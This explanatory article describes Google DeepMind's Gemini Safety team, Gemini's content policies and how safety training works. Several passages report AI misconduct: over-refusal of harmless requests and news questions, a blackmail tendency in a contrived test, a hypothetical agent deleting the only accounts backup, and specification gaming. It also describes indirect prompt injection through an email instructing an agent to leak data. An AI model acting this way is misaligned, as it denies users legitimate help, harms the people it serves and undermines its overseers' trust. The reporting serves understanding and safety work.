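# What Google DeepMind's Gemini Safety team does: policies, training data and safety training for Gemini

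## The team and what it answers for

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini family of large AI models. The models take in text, images, audio and video, and produce answers, computer code and, increasingly, actions in other software. The laboratory's Gemini Safety team is responsible for how the models behave when a reply could hurt someone or when a model might serve some people worse than others.

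Google's technical reports on Gemini credit the whole Gemini organisation. Its model cards, which are short public documents on each model's design, limits and test results, don't credit a single team either. A technical report's passage on safety training is therefore good evidence about Gemini but doesn't reliably show who did the training. The team appears mainly in job advertisements. Employers write these to attract candidates, and they describe what one new hire would do, which may be a small part of the team's work. But they are recent and specific, and several from 2026 name the team.

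### How a model becomes a chatbot

The duties in the advertisements are hard to understand without some idea of how a company builds a chatbot. The first step is pretraining, in which a training procedure tunes a model, initially a very large set of adjustable numbers, until it is good at predicting the next piece of an enormous collection of text and other data. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any kind of document, including abuse and bad medical advice, because the collection contains plenty of both and the procedure rewards accurate prediction regardless of content.

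Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it is meant to shape behaviour. One method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Engineers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer that somebody has written or chosen, and train the model to imitate those answers. If a user asks how to open a locked door, the paired answer might explain when to call a locksmith and how to prove that the house is yours. After training on enough pairs, the model answers new prompts in the same manner.

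Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on answers it writes itself. These answers need grades, and people are too slow to grade millions. So the engineers ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, then train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices. The reward model gives any answer a score, r. In the textbook version, training fits the scores so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores two points higher. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF can thus discourage bad habits that no one thought to cover in the SFT examples. Its weak point is the reward model, because high scores for smooth evasions would train the chatbot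 to evade.

In the last stage, Google puts the trained model into an app or service and can add other software around it. One such addition is a safety filter, a separate classifier that checks the prompt or the answer and blocks or flags it. Engineers can replace this kind of filter without retraining the model, but it can't write a better answer to replace one it blocks.

### What the advertisements ask for

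A March 2026 job advertisement from Google DeepMind (GDM), *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, describes the team as "accountable for the safety and fairness behavior of GDM's latest Gemini models". By that description, the team is responsible for how the models behave as well as for research on them.

Most of the listed duties are hands-on. The new scientist would do post-training on models that take text, images, video or audio and answer in text. Google DeepMind does not mention the generation of images or video, so it is unclear whether the team is also responsible for pictures that Google's models produce. The scientist would also work on "agentic capabilities", a model's ability to use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. They would make Gemini more resistant to people who deliberately try to trick it into producing harmful output, design tests that find gaps in safety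 and fairness, and run experiments to close those gaps.

The advertisement doesn't define fairness, but it comes closest in its aim that the models should be safe, "maximally helpful, and work for everyone". That aim also makes the same people responsible for harmful answers and for needlessly unhelpful ones. A team responsible only for harm could easily succeed by training the model to refuse anything doubtful. Google DeepMind kept the same duties in a later version of the advertisement and added a preference for "strong experimental taste", meaning good judgement about what is worth testing and against which baselines. The work evidently involves a good deal of trial and error.

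Google DeepMind says the team's technology is used in the Gemini app, the Cloud API and Search. Other companies use the API to send requests to Gemini from their own software. A good reason to have a safety team working on the model itself is that behavior learned in post-training carries over to all three, whereas a filter Google attaches to the app protects only the app.

By June 2026 Google was also looking for someone senior to run part of this work. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) describes a job in Gemini Safety designing SFT and reinforcement-learning recipes and taking them from research to the production model. Google's stated reason is that older safety methods are not enough for agents. The scientist would also recruit more people and develop ways to measure whether training makes models safer in real use, "not just on benchmarks".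 These duties suggest that the work is still short of staff, and perhaps of reliable measurements too. Another posting for the same job requires five years' experience in safety or alignment, including RLHF, reward modelling and "out-of-model safety systems" such as filters.

One part of the team works largely on those outer defences. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) places the Frontier Safety Mitigation team "within the Gemini Safety team". That team deals with severe misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons along with conventional explosives. The engineer would build classifiers that detect misuse, systems that respond to persistent offenders by recording strikes against their accounts, and monitoring that combines signals from separate sessions. The monitoring is needed because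 training alone could hardly catch someone who splits a question about a weapon into ten innocent-looking questions and asks them in ten different chats, since no single chat gives the model a reason to refuse.

The Frontier Safety Mitigation work contributes to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for testing and guarding against severe harms from its most capable models. Measuring the dangers is a separate job. The person hired as Google's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* would study and rank the risks, including loss of human control over AI systems.

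### The neighbouring teams

More than one group at Google DeepMind has "safety" in its name, and outsiders easily confuse them. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Rohin Shah leads, works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team aims to reduce existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or future, and that it deals with more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of the laboratory does. Much of the team's research rests on arguments about systems that do not exist yet. Farquhar and Shah acknowledge that this focus on the future has probably made the team late to some useful work on present models.

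Gemini Safety handles cases like Gemini giving a teenager dangerous dieting advice today, while AGI Safety studies the risk that a future model might behave well only while it believes someone is watching. But the division between the two teams has become less clear. Farquhar and Shah expect their AGI Safety team to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice, partly through "control", meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model's aims are wrong. Google also wants its senior Gemini Safety scientist to bring AGI Safety's alignment research into practical training. The two teams may soon be working on the same training runs, if they aren't already.

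That scientist would also work closely with the Gemini post-training organisation, which shapes the model's behaviour in general. In an advertisement for the Gemini Post-Training team, Google DeepMind mentions, for example, answers that mix text with images, charts and interactive widgets. Safety training is applied to the same model, so a change that makes answers livelier can also make them less careful, and vice versa. This is presumably why Google asks the senior scientist for experience in influencing other teams and resolving conflicting incentives.

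A third neighbouring team, Responsible Development and Innovation (ReDI), researches ethics and policy. Google DeepMind's *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher* describes the task as spotting risks from new abilities, such as persuasion, personalisation and robotics, and writing guidelines and policies to address them. The team would handle questions such as how hard an assistant may try to change a user's mind.

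The product teams build the finished model into the app, Search and other products. Google's central Trust and Safety department, which fights abuse across all of the company's products, supports them. One of the department's groups keeps the records of tests and safeguards that inform decisions about individual products, according to Google's *Principal Model Launch Specialist, Responsible AI*. A separate review forum at Google DeepMind decides whether to approve new models, according to Google's February 2026 responsibility report.

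The advertisements do not name the head of Gemini Safety, but public documents from 2026 name some people in related roles. Laurie Richardson, vice president for Trust and Safety at Google, and Helen King, vice president for Responsibility at Google DeepMind, signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). In October, Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa presented Google's approach to safety and security for Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). This suggests that Dragan and Popa are senior in this area, but it is not evidence that either runs the team.

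### Does the team write the rules?

There is good evidence that the Gemini Safety team trains Gemini models to follow Gemini's safety policies, the written list of harmful content that the models should not generate. Short descriptions of the team commonly credit it with "defining" those policies too, but that is doubtful.

The Gemini Safety job advertisements don't list writing policy as a duty, but the ReDI advertisement lists it near the top. Google DeepMind expects the ReDI researcher to produce "ideal model behaviour policies that inform model development and steer evaluations", convert them into standard training datasets and test protocols, and help the development teams interpret and apply them. By this description, the rules start in ReDI, which passes them on as documents and data to the people who train the model.

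This evidence is limited in two ways. Gemini Safety was advertising for research scientists and engineers, so it might not have mentioned policy writers even if it employed them. The ReDI job concerns emerging risks and may have little to do with the older core of the policies, which covers subjects such as hate speech and child safety. The Trust and Safety department has its own policy specialists for those subjects, and neither advertisement shows who wrote that part of the policies.

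Gemini Safety also helps define the rules in a looser sense. A written rule against dangerous advice, for example, leaves thousands of cases open, and somebody has to decide whether a given answer about fasting or fireworks breaks it. Whoever designs the tests and picks the training examples makes many of those decisions, and Google DeepMind assigns the design of safety and fairness tests to Gemini Safety. Other groups probably write at least some of the rules, and Gemini Safety likely has a large say in what they mean in practice.

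In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind, to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google, *Building for our AI future*). According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, as part of a reorganisation in early September 2026.

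Despite the headline, the team that moved to global affairs is probably not Gemini Safety, since a group that trains models would not fit well there. It is more likely to be ReDI, or a larger team that includes ReDI, but this is a guess. If it is right, the people who write rules for Gemini's behaviour and the people who train Gemini to follow them now report to different parts of the company.

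## Deciding what Gemini should and should not say

Google publishes short versions of the main rules for Gemini. One list covers the Gemini app, another covers its underlying models, and a separate policy covers users. Google has also written down what a good answer should do.

### The app's list

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* set out six kinds of output that Gemini should avoid. Under child safety, Gemini should not produce anything that exploits or sexualises children, and Google sets no minimum level of harm for this rule to apply.

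The rule on dangerous activities covers output that would "encourage or enable" something harmful in the real world. Google's examples are instructions for suicide or self-harm (including eating disorders), advice on buying illegal drugs, and guides to building weapons. Either encouraging or enabling harm is enough to break the rule, so it covers a message that urges someone to stop eating but gives no instructions, as well as an accurate bomb-making guide with a disapproving tone. "Enable" is harder to apply than "encourage" because even an ordinary chemistry lesson could help someone do harm.

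The violence and gore category is different because it covers content that may harm nobody. Google wants Gemini to avoid "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional", such as excessive blood or gratuitous cruelty to animals. Google's stated aim for the app is to prevent offence as well as harm, and this rule seems mostly about offence.

Google's policy on harmful factual inaccuracies covers only errors that could significantly damage someone's health, safety or finances. Its examples include medical information that conflicts with established consensus, false disaster alerts and inaccurate news about ongoing violence. A wrong dose for a child's medicine would probably violate the policy, but a wrong date for a medieval battle would not.

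The harassment category covers incitement, bullying, threats and discrimination. Google's examples include calls to kill people and comparisons of protected groups to animals. Google defines discrimination using the phrase "a legally protected characteristic" but doesn't say which country's law applies, though protected characteristics differ between countries. The last category, sexually explicit material, covers pornography, erotic content and depictions of rape or sexual abuse.

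Google then qualifies the whole list by saying that context matters and that it considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses when it evaluates an output. A description of a wound can therefore be fine in a first-aid lesson. Google doesn't say how much weight it gives a good purpose or which categories such a purpose can excuse, though presumably no artistic purpose excuses child abuse material.

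Google also admits that Gemini will sometimes break these rules. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer one day and a bad one the next. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, says that Gemini may refuse a reasonable request or answer one it should have refused. Google notes that a mistaken refusal can look like political bias if Gemini declines a question about one side of an issue and answers the same question about the other. The app also checks draft answers against the guidelines before it shows one to the user.

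Google promises to update the guidelines as it learns how people use the app, but the current text is the same as the version it had online in 2024, apart from a corrected typo.

### The models' list

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also lists six kinds of harmful content: child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. Most of this overlaps with the app's list, but the card lists hate speech and harassment separately. Unlike the app's list, the card's list doesn't include violence and gore or factual errors outside medicine, such as a false flood warning.

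The card's medical rule is stricter than the app's. It covers any advice contrary to consensus, while the app's rule covers only medical errors that risk significant harm. If Gemini told someone that a harmless herbal tea cures colds, it would break the card's rule but probably not the app's.

Google does not explain the differences, but one plausible reason is that the same model serves customers with different needs, through the app, AI Mode in Google Search and outside developers. A studio writing a horror game needs a model that can describe injuries, and so does a firm that screens war footage. An emergency-planning company may want fake disaster alerts for its drills. If Google trained the model to refuse all of this, these customers could not turn the refusals off. It makes more sense to limit the model's own list to content that is bad in almost any product and let each product add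 restrictions. Google DeepMind lists safety filters among its "product-level mitigations" in the card, which fits this explanation.

The lists may differ less than they appear to, however. Google DeepMind introduces the six items with "including", so there may be others. For instance, Google has said that the model policies are also meant to keep Gemini from revealing harmful personal data, which appears on neither list. So the absence of gore from the card is only weak evidence that developers face no limits on it.

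For the first Gemini models, in 2023, Google worked with about 20 types of harm. The list of six items is shorter, but that doesn't show that Google has relaxed its rules, because a heading as broad as "dangerous content" could cover several of those types.

### The rules for users

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to users, who can break it even when Gemini writes nothing objectionable. Suppose someone asks for a polite email confirming a parcel delivery, then sends it to thousands of strangers with a link that steals their passwords. The sender has broken Google's rule against phishing, even though the text Gemini wrote was harmless and it had no reason to refuse.

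Much of the policy concerns conduct of this kind. Google forbids users to track people without their consent, or to deceive others by impersonating someone or presenting generated text as purely human work. It also forbids unsupervised automated decisions that seriously damage people's rights in areas such as employment and housing. If a landlord's software uses Gemini to rank applicants, the model usually has no way to detect whether a person will review the ranking.

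Enforcement is different too. According to Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company looks for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers, and notifies users when it confirms a violation. Repeat offenders may lose access to the AI products or face restrictions on their whole Google account, and they can appeal. Developers accept the same policy when they use the Gemini API, and Google's Trust and Safety team scans their traffic for violations, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. For example, a developer whose horror game describes injuries in detail is still not allowed to use Gemini to incite real violence.

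The exceptions for users are broader than the app's. Google may allow uses for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, as well as uses whose benefits to the public substantially outweigh their harms. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google said that its December 2024 rewording introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement, though it did add language on exceptions. All of this can be true only if Google was already making such exceptions without having written them down.

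### When Gemini may refuse

Google calls its positive goals for the model desiderata, and it set out two of them in 2025 alongside the policies for Gemini 2.5. The first is to help the user. Gemini should fulfil the request, and may refuse only if no possible response would meet the user's goals without violating a policy. If the most obvious answer would break a rule, the model has to look for another one before refusing.

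The second desideratum is to assume good intent. If Gemini has to refuse, it should do so respectfully and without guessing at the user's motives. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, for example, Gemini can name the combinations to avoid and explain the danger without describing how to produce a large quantity of gas. A flat refusal would fail the first desideratum, since a useful and permitted answer exists. A refusal that says Gemini won't help poison anyone would fail the second as well. Google DeepMind tests new models for both faults, scoring the tone of refusals and how well a model responds to borderline prompts while staying safe.

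The word "goals" in the first desideratum is hard to interpret. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* gives the example of a user who asks how to do the Tide Pod challenge, an internet dare that involves swallowing a capsule of laundry detergent. Google wants Gemini to explain in general terms what the challenge is and warn of the risks, but not to give detailed instructions. The user may only be curious about the challenge. If the user wants to take part, this answer doesn't meet that goal, and the strict wording would allow Gemini to refuse, but Google evidently prefers a partial answer even then.

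Gemini shouldn't assume that a user is malicious, and a purpose such as art or education counts in the user's favour, but the model can't check whether someone who claims to be a novelist is telling the truth. A sensible response is to consider how much harm the answer could do if the claim were false. A gory paragraph would do little damage, but a working recipe for a nerve agent would be equally dangerous even if the user did put it in a novel.

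### The 2024 code and the election rule

Google released the app guidelines and its approach document together in July 2024. The release followed a series of embarrassing incidents in which Google's AI summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024).

Much of this behaviour code concerns opinions. Google wants Gemini to follow instructions without conveying beliefs of its own, and accepts that users will create things others find offensive. If a user asks for a letter arguing that lower taxes help communities, Gemini should just write it. If a user asks whether North or South Dakota is better, it should say that people differ and offer a range of information. But if a user wants arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should first explain that it wasn't, and then give some of the popular arguments.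 So Google considers it legitimate to ask for a one-sided political case, but wants Gemini to correct factual falsehoods. Plenty of real requests involve both, such as a letter for lower taxes built around a false statistic, and Google gives no example of these.

Under the code as Axios reported it, Gemini was also to avoid answering if someone asked whom to vote for in the next US presidential election, and to refer the person to Google Search. This rule was part of a wider restriction that Google had announced in December 2023, which in practice went well beyond voting advice. In July 2024 Gemini refused to answer questions about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, and a Google spokesperson said it was "responding as intended", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. That refusal is hard to reconcile with the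 desiderata that Google published in 2025, because an accurate account of a news event breaks none of the listed policies.

The broad restriction no longer holds, at least in the United States. Google has dropped the election example from its page. Gemini responded to election queries in a quick test in June, described in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026). In September, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced that Google was adding polling places, registration deadlines and live results to the Gemini app. The old caution had some basis, though. In a study reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), nearly a third of the voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated.

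Google's products still answer some questions differently. In October, Katz (2026) found in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that the Gemini app named Joe Biden as the winner, while AI Mode sent users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission. AI Mode also runs on Gemini models, so the evasion probably came from something Google added in Search.

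It is less clear whether Gemini will still decline to recommend a candidate. It is trained to avoid political answers that could expose bias, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), and it repeatedly refused to fill in political quizzes in tests described in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. But AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that Gemini ranked candidates in Brazil's presidential election when reporters asked for the best ones, weeks after the country's electoral court banned chatbots from doing so. Google replied that Gemini's responses follow users' prompts and don't necessarily reflect the company's views.

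Google may have tightened the Brazilian version since then. Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) described a block on questions about candidates there in September, but the small Brazilian outlet gives no clear source for its quotations. If Google still has a rule against endorsements, it is narrower than the 2024 restriction, and Gemini doesn't follow it reliably.

### An illustration: the novelist's massacre

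This invented example shows how the policies and desiderata work together. A novelist asks the Gemini app for a realistically brutal scene in which a soldier walks through a village after a massacre.

The only obviously relevant category is violence and gore. Google's rule explicitly covers fictional violence. It also covers "shocking" violence, and a massacre scene has to shock to work as literature. The scene therefore needs the artistic exception, which depends on whether the violence is gratuitous. The first desideratum then rules out a refusal, because Gemini can surely write a harrowing scene with bodies, some wounds and the soldier's reactions. It should write that scene without a lecture.

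If the novelist then asks for another draft with two full pages of injuries, the request is closer to "excessive". Gemini might reasonably add some detail and say that it has left out the rest, but it should not hint that the writer enjoys gore. A publisher who had built a writing tool on the API might get both pages, because nothing on the model card's list clearly forbids them.

The decision is easier if the novelist wants the scene where the soldier builds a bomb to give correct ingredients and quantities. The rule on dangerous activities applies, because readers could follow the instructions whatever the author's purpose. Gemini can still describe the soldier's shaking hands and the smell of the workshop, which is probably enough for the chapter.

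The two pages of injuries are still the hard case. Google publishes no example of a violent passage it would accept, so two careful reviewers could disagree about that draft and both cite the guidelines.

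## Training the policies into the model

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that generation of models, contains Google's fullest published account of how it trains a model to follow the safety policies. Google first builds metrics from the policies and desiderata and turns most of these metrics into automatic tests. It then filters some of the pretraining data, collects prompts likely to elicit bad answers, trains the model on good answers to them, and finishes with reinforcement learning.

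Google describes later models in less detail. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement-learning data and human-preference data, but doesn't explain how it made them. The 2025 account is therefore the best guide available, though some practices have probably changed since.

### The data the model starts from

In a December 2025 transparency report, Google says that it gets some of its training data by crawling the public internet, which contains a lot that the policies forbid Gemini to write. Google applies safety filtering to the pretraining data only for its "strictest policies". It doesn't name them, but the policy on child sexual abuse is almost certainly one. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of smaller open models built with Gemini's technology, gives a little more detail. For those models, Google used simple rules and classifiers to remove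 harmful or low-quality content and some personal information.

Google has to decide how much harmful text to remove from the pre-training data. A model trained without any racist insults would probably be bad at recognising them, and so of little use to a forum moderator. If the insults stay in, post-training has to teach the model when not to use them. Google's filter is narrow, which suggests that Google mostly prefers to keep such text and rely on post-training.

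Google also uses "conditional pre-training", a term it doesn't explain. In published research, this usually means labelling documents instead of deleting them. A developer might put one tag in front of abusive pages and another in front of the rest, so that the model learns what kind of text follows each tag. The developer then runs the finished model with the tag for non-abusive text. The model can still recognise abuse but is less likely to produce it. If Google does something similar, it has to decide which qualities to label and how reliable the labels need to be.

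Since Gemini 2.0, Google has also tested how easily the pretrained model can be steered towards different viewpoints and values, which it says helps with alignment later. This makes sense, because if a model could argue only one side about taxes, it would be hard to get a balanced answer from it through post-training.

### Finding prompts that cause trouble

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so a random sample of them would teach a model little about safety. For the SFT stage, Google looks for adversarial prompts, which are likely to draw out a bad answer. Some come from models and tools that probe Gemini for weaknesses, and others come from people who find harmful behaviour by talking to it. Google tries to make the prompts cover every safety policy across the model's common uses.

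Google was more specific about the first Gemini models, in 2023. Policy experts and engineers wrote prompts based on failures they had seen. Google also had capable language models generate more prompts from a policy and seed words, such as the hate speech policy and words referring to a particular demographic group. A third source was automated red teaming, in which models search for prompts that make Gemini fail.

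Google learned in 2023 that safety training can generalise poorly. Its text-only safety examples were ineffective against harmful requests that combined text with images, so it had to build separate datasets for those. Languages caused a similar problem. Hate speech targets different groups in Japan than in the United States, so translated American examples would miss much of the hate speech in Japan. Google asked experts on each region which topics mattered there.

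Developers also choose the mix of training prompts. If nearly every prompt that mentions knives is designed to elicit a harmful answer, the model may learn to refuse harmless questions about cooking.

### The policy as a constitution

Google then needs good answers to these prompts. In 2023, people wrote some of the answers, and Google produced others with a procedure it called "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, called the constitution.

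Google used versions of its content policies as the constitution. It gave them to a language model, which revised draft answers and chose between several candidates. Each type of harm had its own text. The text for controversial subjects, such as elections, encouraged the model to stay neutral.

Suppose a user asks which party ruined the economy, and the draft answer blames one of them. The model receives the draft and an instruction to be neutral, then writes several revisions. It picks the one that best fits the instruction, perhaps an account of how economists judge each party's record. The user's question and the chosen answer become an SFT example. Anthropic's method leaves the constitution out of that example, so the trained model learns to answer as if the constitution were in its prompt.

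Google trained on policies as well as individual cases because new kinds of harmful request appear constantly, and it is hard to fix each one quickly and make the fix cover its variants. Google found it worthwhile to have models reason step by step using the concepts in the policies. Ideally, a model that has learned why one dangerous internet dare is a problem will recognise the next one.

*Gemini 2.5* still describes Google's recipes as loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, and people still revised some answers. The paper no longer mentions inserting policy text or choosing between candidates. Google may have kept both, since the paper also says that Google was relying more on the model itself for quality control throughout post-training. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that a larger "teacher" model wrote most of the SFT answers for that family of open models.

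The answers also depend on what Google considers good at the time. In 2023 it illustrated its progress by comparing two responses to a request for a credible-looking website claiming that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, wrote the page. The newer Gemini model called the project "ethically questionable", recommended reliable scientific sources and suggested clear disclaimers if the page was satire. Google labelled the newer answer "safer and more helpful". That answer would probably be rated lower under the later guidelines, which say Gemini should correct a false belief about the moon landing but still give the popular arguments for it. A model trained on many answers like the flat-Earth one would learn to lecture people.

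### Why deleting bad examples may not work

Simply deleting bad answers from the SFT data often works surprisingly badly, according to *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), an informal report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally.

The researchers studied odd habits of Gemini models, including date confusion, in which the model doubted that the year was really 2026, and a tendency to blackmail people in a highly contrived test scenario. They trained a pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, a different model that lacked these habits. In one run the answers came from Olmo's training data, which other companies' models had written, and in another they came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Although the prompts were identical, both habits persisted only with the Gemini answers.

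The researchers then changed only part of the data. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's in those cases removed the date confusion, but deleting the cases had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail when they replaced or deleted the 540 cases that involved role-play. The researchers suspect that related behaviour in the remaining answers "leaks in" and makes up for the deleted cases, but they don't know exactly how.

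These results are preliminary, and a third habit, expressing negative emotion, did not depend much on which model wrote the answers. None of the three habits violates the content policies. Still, the experiment favours replacing a bad answer, as Google does, over deleting it. It is also a reason to be careful about who writes the replacement, because a Gemini model that revises answers could pass on habits that nobody was looking for.

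### Reward models and critics

The last stage is Google's version of RLHF. Google calls it reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, because the scores come from both a reward model and a critic.

The reward model learns mostly from people's comparisons, which are usually easier to collect than ideal answers. The Bradley-Terry formula, 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), is the usual way to turn the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that people will choose A. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If they choose it more often than that, training widens the gap between the scores, and if less often, training narrows it. Google used this method for Gemma's reward model and said in *Gemma* that it had trained Gemini's similarly.

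The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73, so a high score means only that people would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, not that it is acceptable. The choice of alternatives therefore matters. If people only compare harmful answers with refusals, they will keep choosing the refusals, and the reward model may learn that refusals are good in general. The training data must also include cases in which a refusal loses to a careful, useful answer. Google noticed in 2023 that the value of human feedback depended greatly on which prompts it selected and how it sampled the answers. For Gemini 2.5, it used special recipes to produce a representative sample.

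The critic is a model that Google prompts to grade answers against a written rubric. It needs no new human data, and engineers can revise the rubric offline. Suppose Google had trained a reward model while Gemini still declined most questions about elections and raters were told to prefer those refusals. Once Google dropped the restriction, it would need new human comparisons to correct the reward model. With a critic, an engineer could rewrite a paragraph of the rubric and check the new grades on stored answers the same day.

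A critic grades only what its rubric covers, so it can miss problems that people comparing two answers may notice, such as a condescending tone. This is a good reason to use both critics and human comparisons, although Google doesn't say how much weight each gets. Google also runs tests throughout this stage to catch any drop in safety or other qualities.

It is unclear how much safety the reinforcement learning adds. For *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, using Gemini's own data mixture, and compared them with the released models. The two groups behaved similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, moral dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that SFT is a good place to intervene. They warned that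 the result might not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

One reader objected that Google's post-training team might be bad at safety reinforcement learning. The experiment can't rule this out, because it tested only Google's own version of reinforcement learning. The tests may also have missed whatever the later training changed, or reinforcement learning may matter more for general quality than for safety. Google found that both stages improved Gemma's performance on automatic tests and in human evaluations.

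### When refusing is too easy

A model that refuses every request never breaks a content policy, but it is useless. Google illustrated this conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness in 2023 with a reply that says only that Gemini can't help because the request violates a policy. Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, so if the scores penalize only violations, a model can score perfectly by refusing everything.

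The scores determine how often the model should refuse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a helpful answer scores 1 point, a refusal 0 and a violation −9. If an attempted answer has a probability p of breaking a policy and is otherwise helpful, its average score is (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p, so answering is better than refusing only when p is below 10%. If a violation scores −99 instead, the limit falls to 1%, and the model should refuse a question about painkillers even if it has a 98% chance of answering properly.

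Changing the penalty reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. Teaching the model answers that are both useful and safe is better because it lowers p itself. Google therefore treats an unjustified refusal as a fault to repair, just like a violation. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen process and Gemini declines because of the word "kill". Under Google's procedure, a model or a person replaces the refusal with the correct command, and Google uses the question and the new answer for SFT. In reinforcement learning, the people comparing answers can choose the useful one, and the critic's rubric can penalise the refusal.

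Balancing safety and helpfulness is still hard. Google acknowledged in *Gemini 2.5* that the 2.0 models, though safer than their predecessors, had refused a wide variety of harmless requests. It trained the 2.5 models specifically to refuse fewer of them.

In February 2024, the Gemini app's new image generator drew racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers, and Google stopped it from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. That is sensible when a user asks for football players and gives no further details, but the tuning hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Raghavan also said that the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended and had refused some harmless prompts.

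Raghavan did not blame a particular team or explain what the tuning involved. A separate image model made the pictures, so the case is weak evidence of how Google was training Gemini to write text. But Google made a familiar mistake. It corrected a real fault, the tendency of image generators to show the same kind of person repeatedly, without paying enough attention to cases where the correction would do harm. Training on examples of wrongful refusal helps prevent the same mistake in text, because the model learns where caution should stop.

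### Why refusals are not enough for agents

All these methods work best when a user asks for something and Gemini gives one answer. In a 2026 job advertisement for a senior Gemini Safety scientist, Google argues that output filtering, refusal tuning and policy guardrails suit such exchanges but are "not enough" for agents that "plan, act, and adapt" over long tasks.

The argument is persuasive. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a company's server, and the agent deletes the only copy of the accounts. The request was innocent and the agent wrote nothing hateful or dangerous, so a filter had nothing to block and the agent had no reason to refuse. It should have checked for a backup or asked before deleting. Refusing late can also be harmful, if an agent stops halfway through moving files. Grading is harder too, because a single score after a hundred steps gives little indication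 of which step was wrong.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material that the agent will read. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's private data. If the user asks for a summary of that email, Gemini should summarise it and ignore the command, rather than refuse the request. Google added adversarial training against these attacks in Gemini 2.5, so it had begun to train for more than refusals well before it published the advertisement.

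In its 2026 responsibility report, Google still lists the older methods, SFT and reinforcement learning, as its ways of aligning models with the content policies. Outside the model, it uses safety filters and "conditional system instructions", which steer the model's output away from harmful content.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section of about one page on model training, at the start of a chapter that also covers safeguards while the model is running, monitoring after launch, action against users' accounts and "AI control". Much later in the report, an alignment assessment examines "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the literal wording of a task while missing its purpose, and overreach presumably means doing more than the user authorised. An agent can do any of these without writing anything that breaks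 a content policy. The report mostly assesses risks, so Google has published much more on how it looks for such behaviour in Gemini 4 than on how it trains the model to avoid it.

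## Testing a model and releasing it

Google starts testing a Gemini model during training. Later, other groups test the model with prompts that the developers can't see, a council reviews the results, and product teams add their own filters. Google then publishes some of the results in a model card.

### Tests during training

The development tests run throughout post-training and afterwards. In the automated tests, the model answers a set of prompts, and software grades the answers for compliance with the safety policies, helpfulness and respectful tone. The developers can presumably see every result, so they can trace a bad score to particular answers and change the training.

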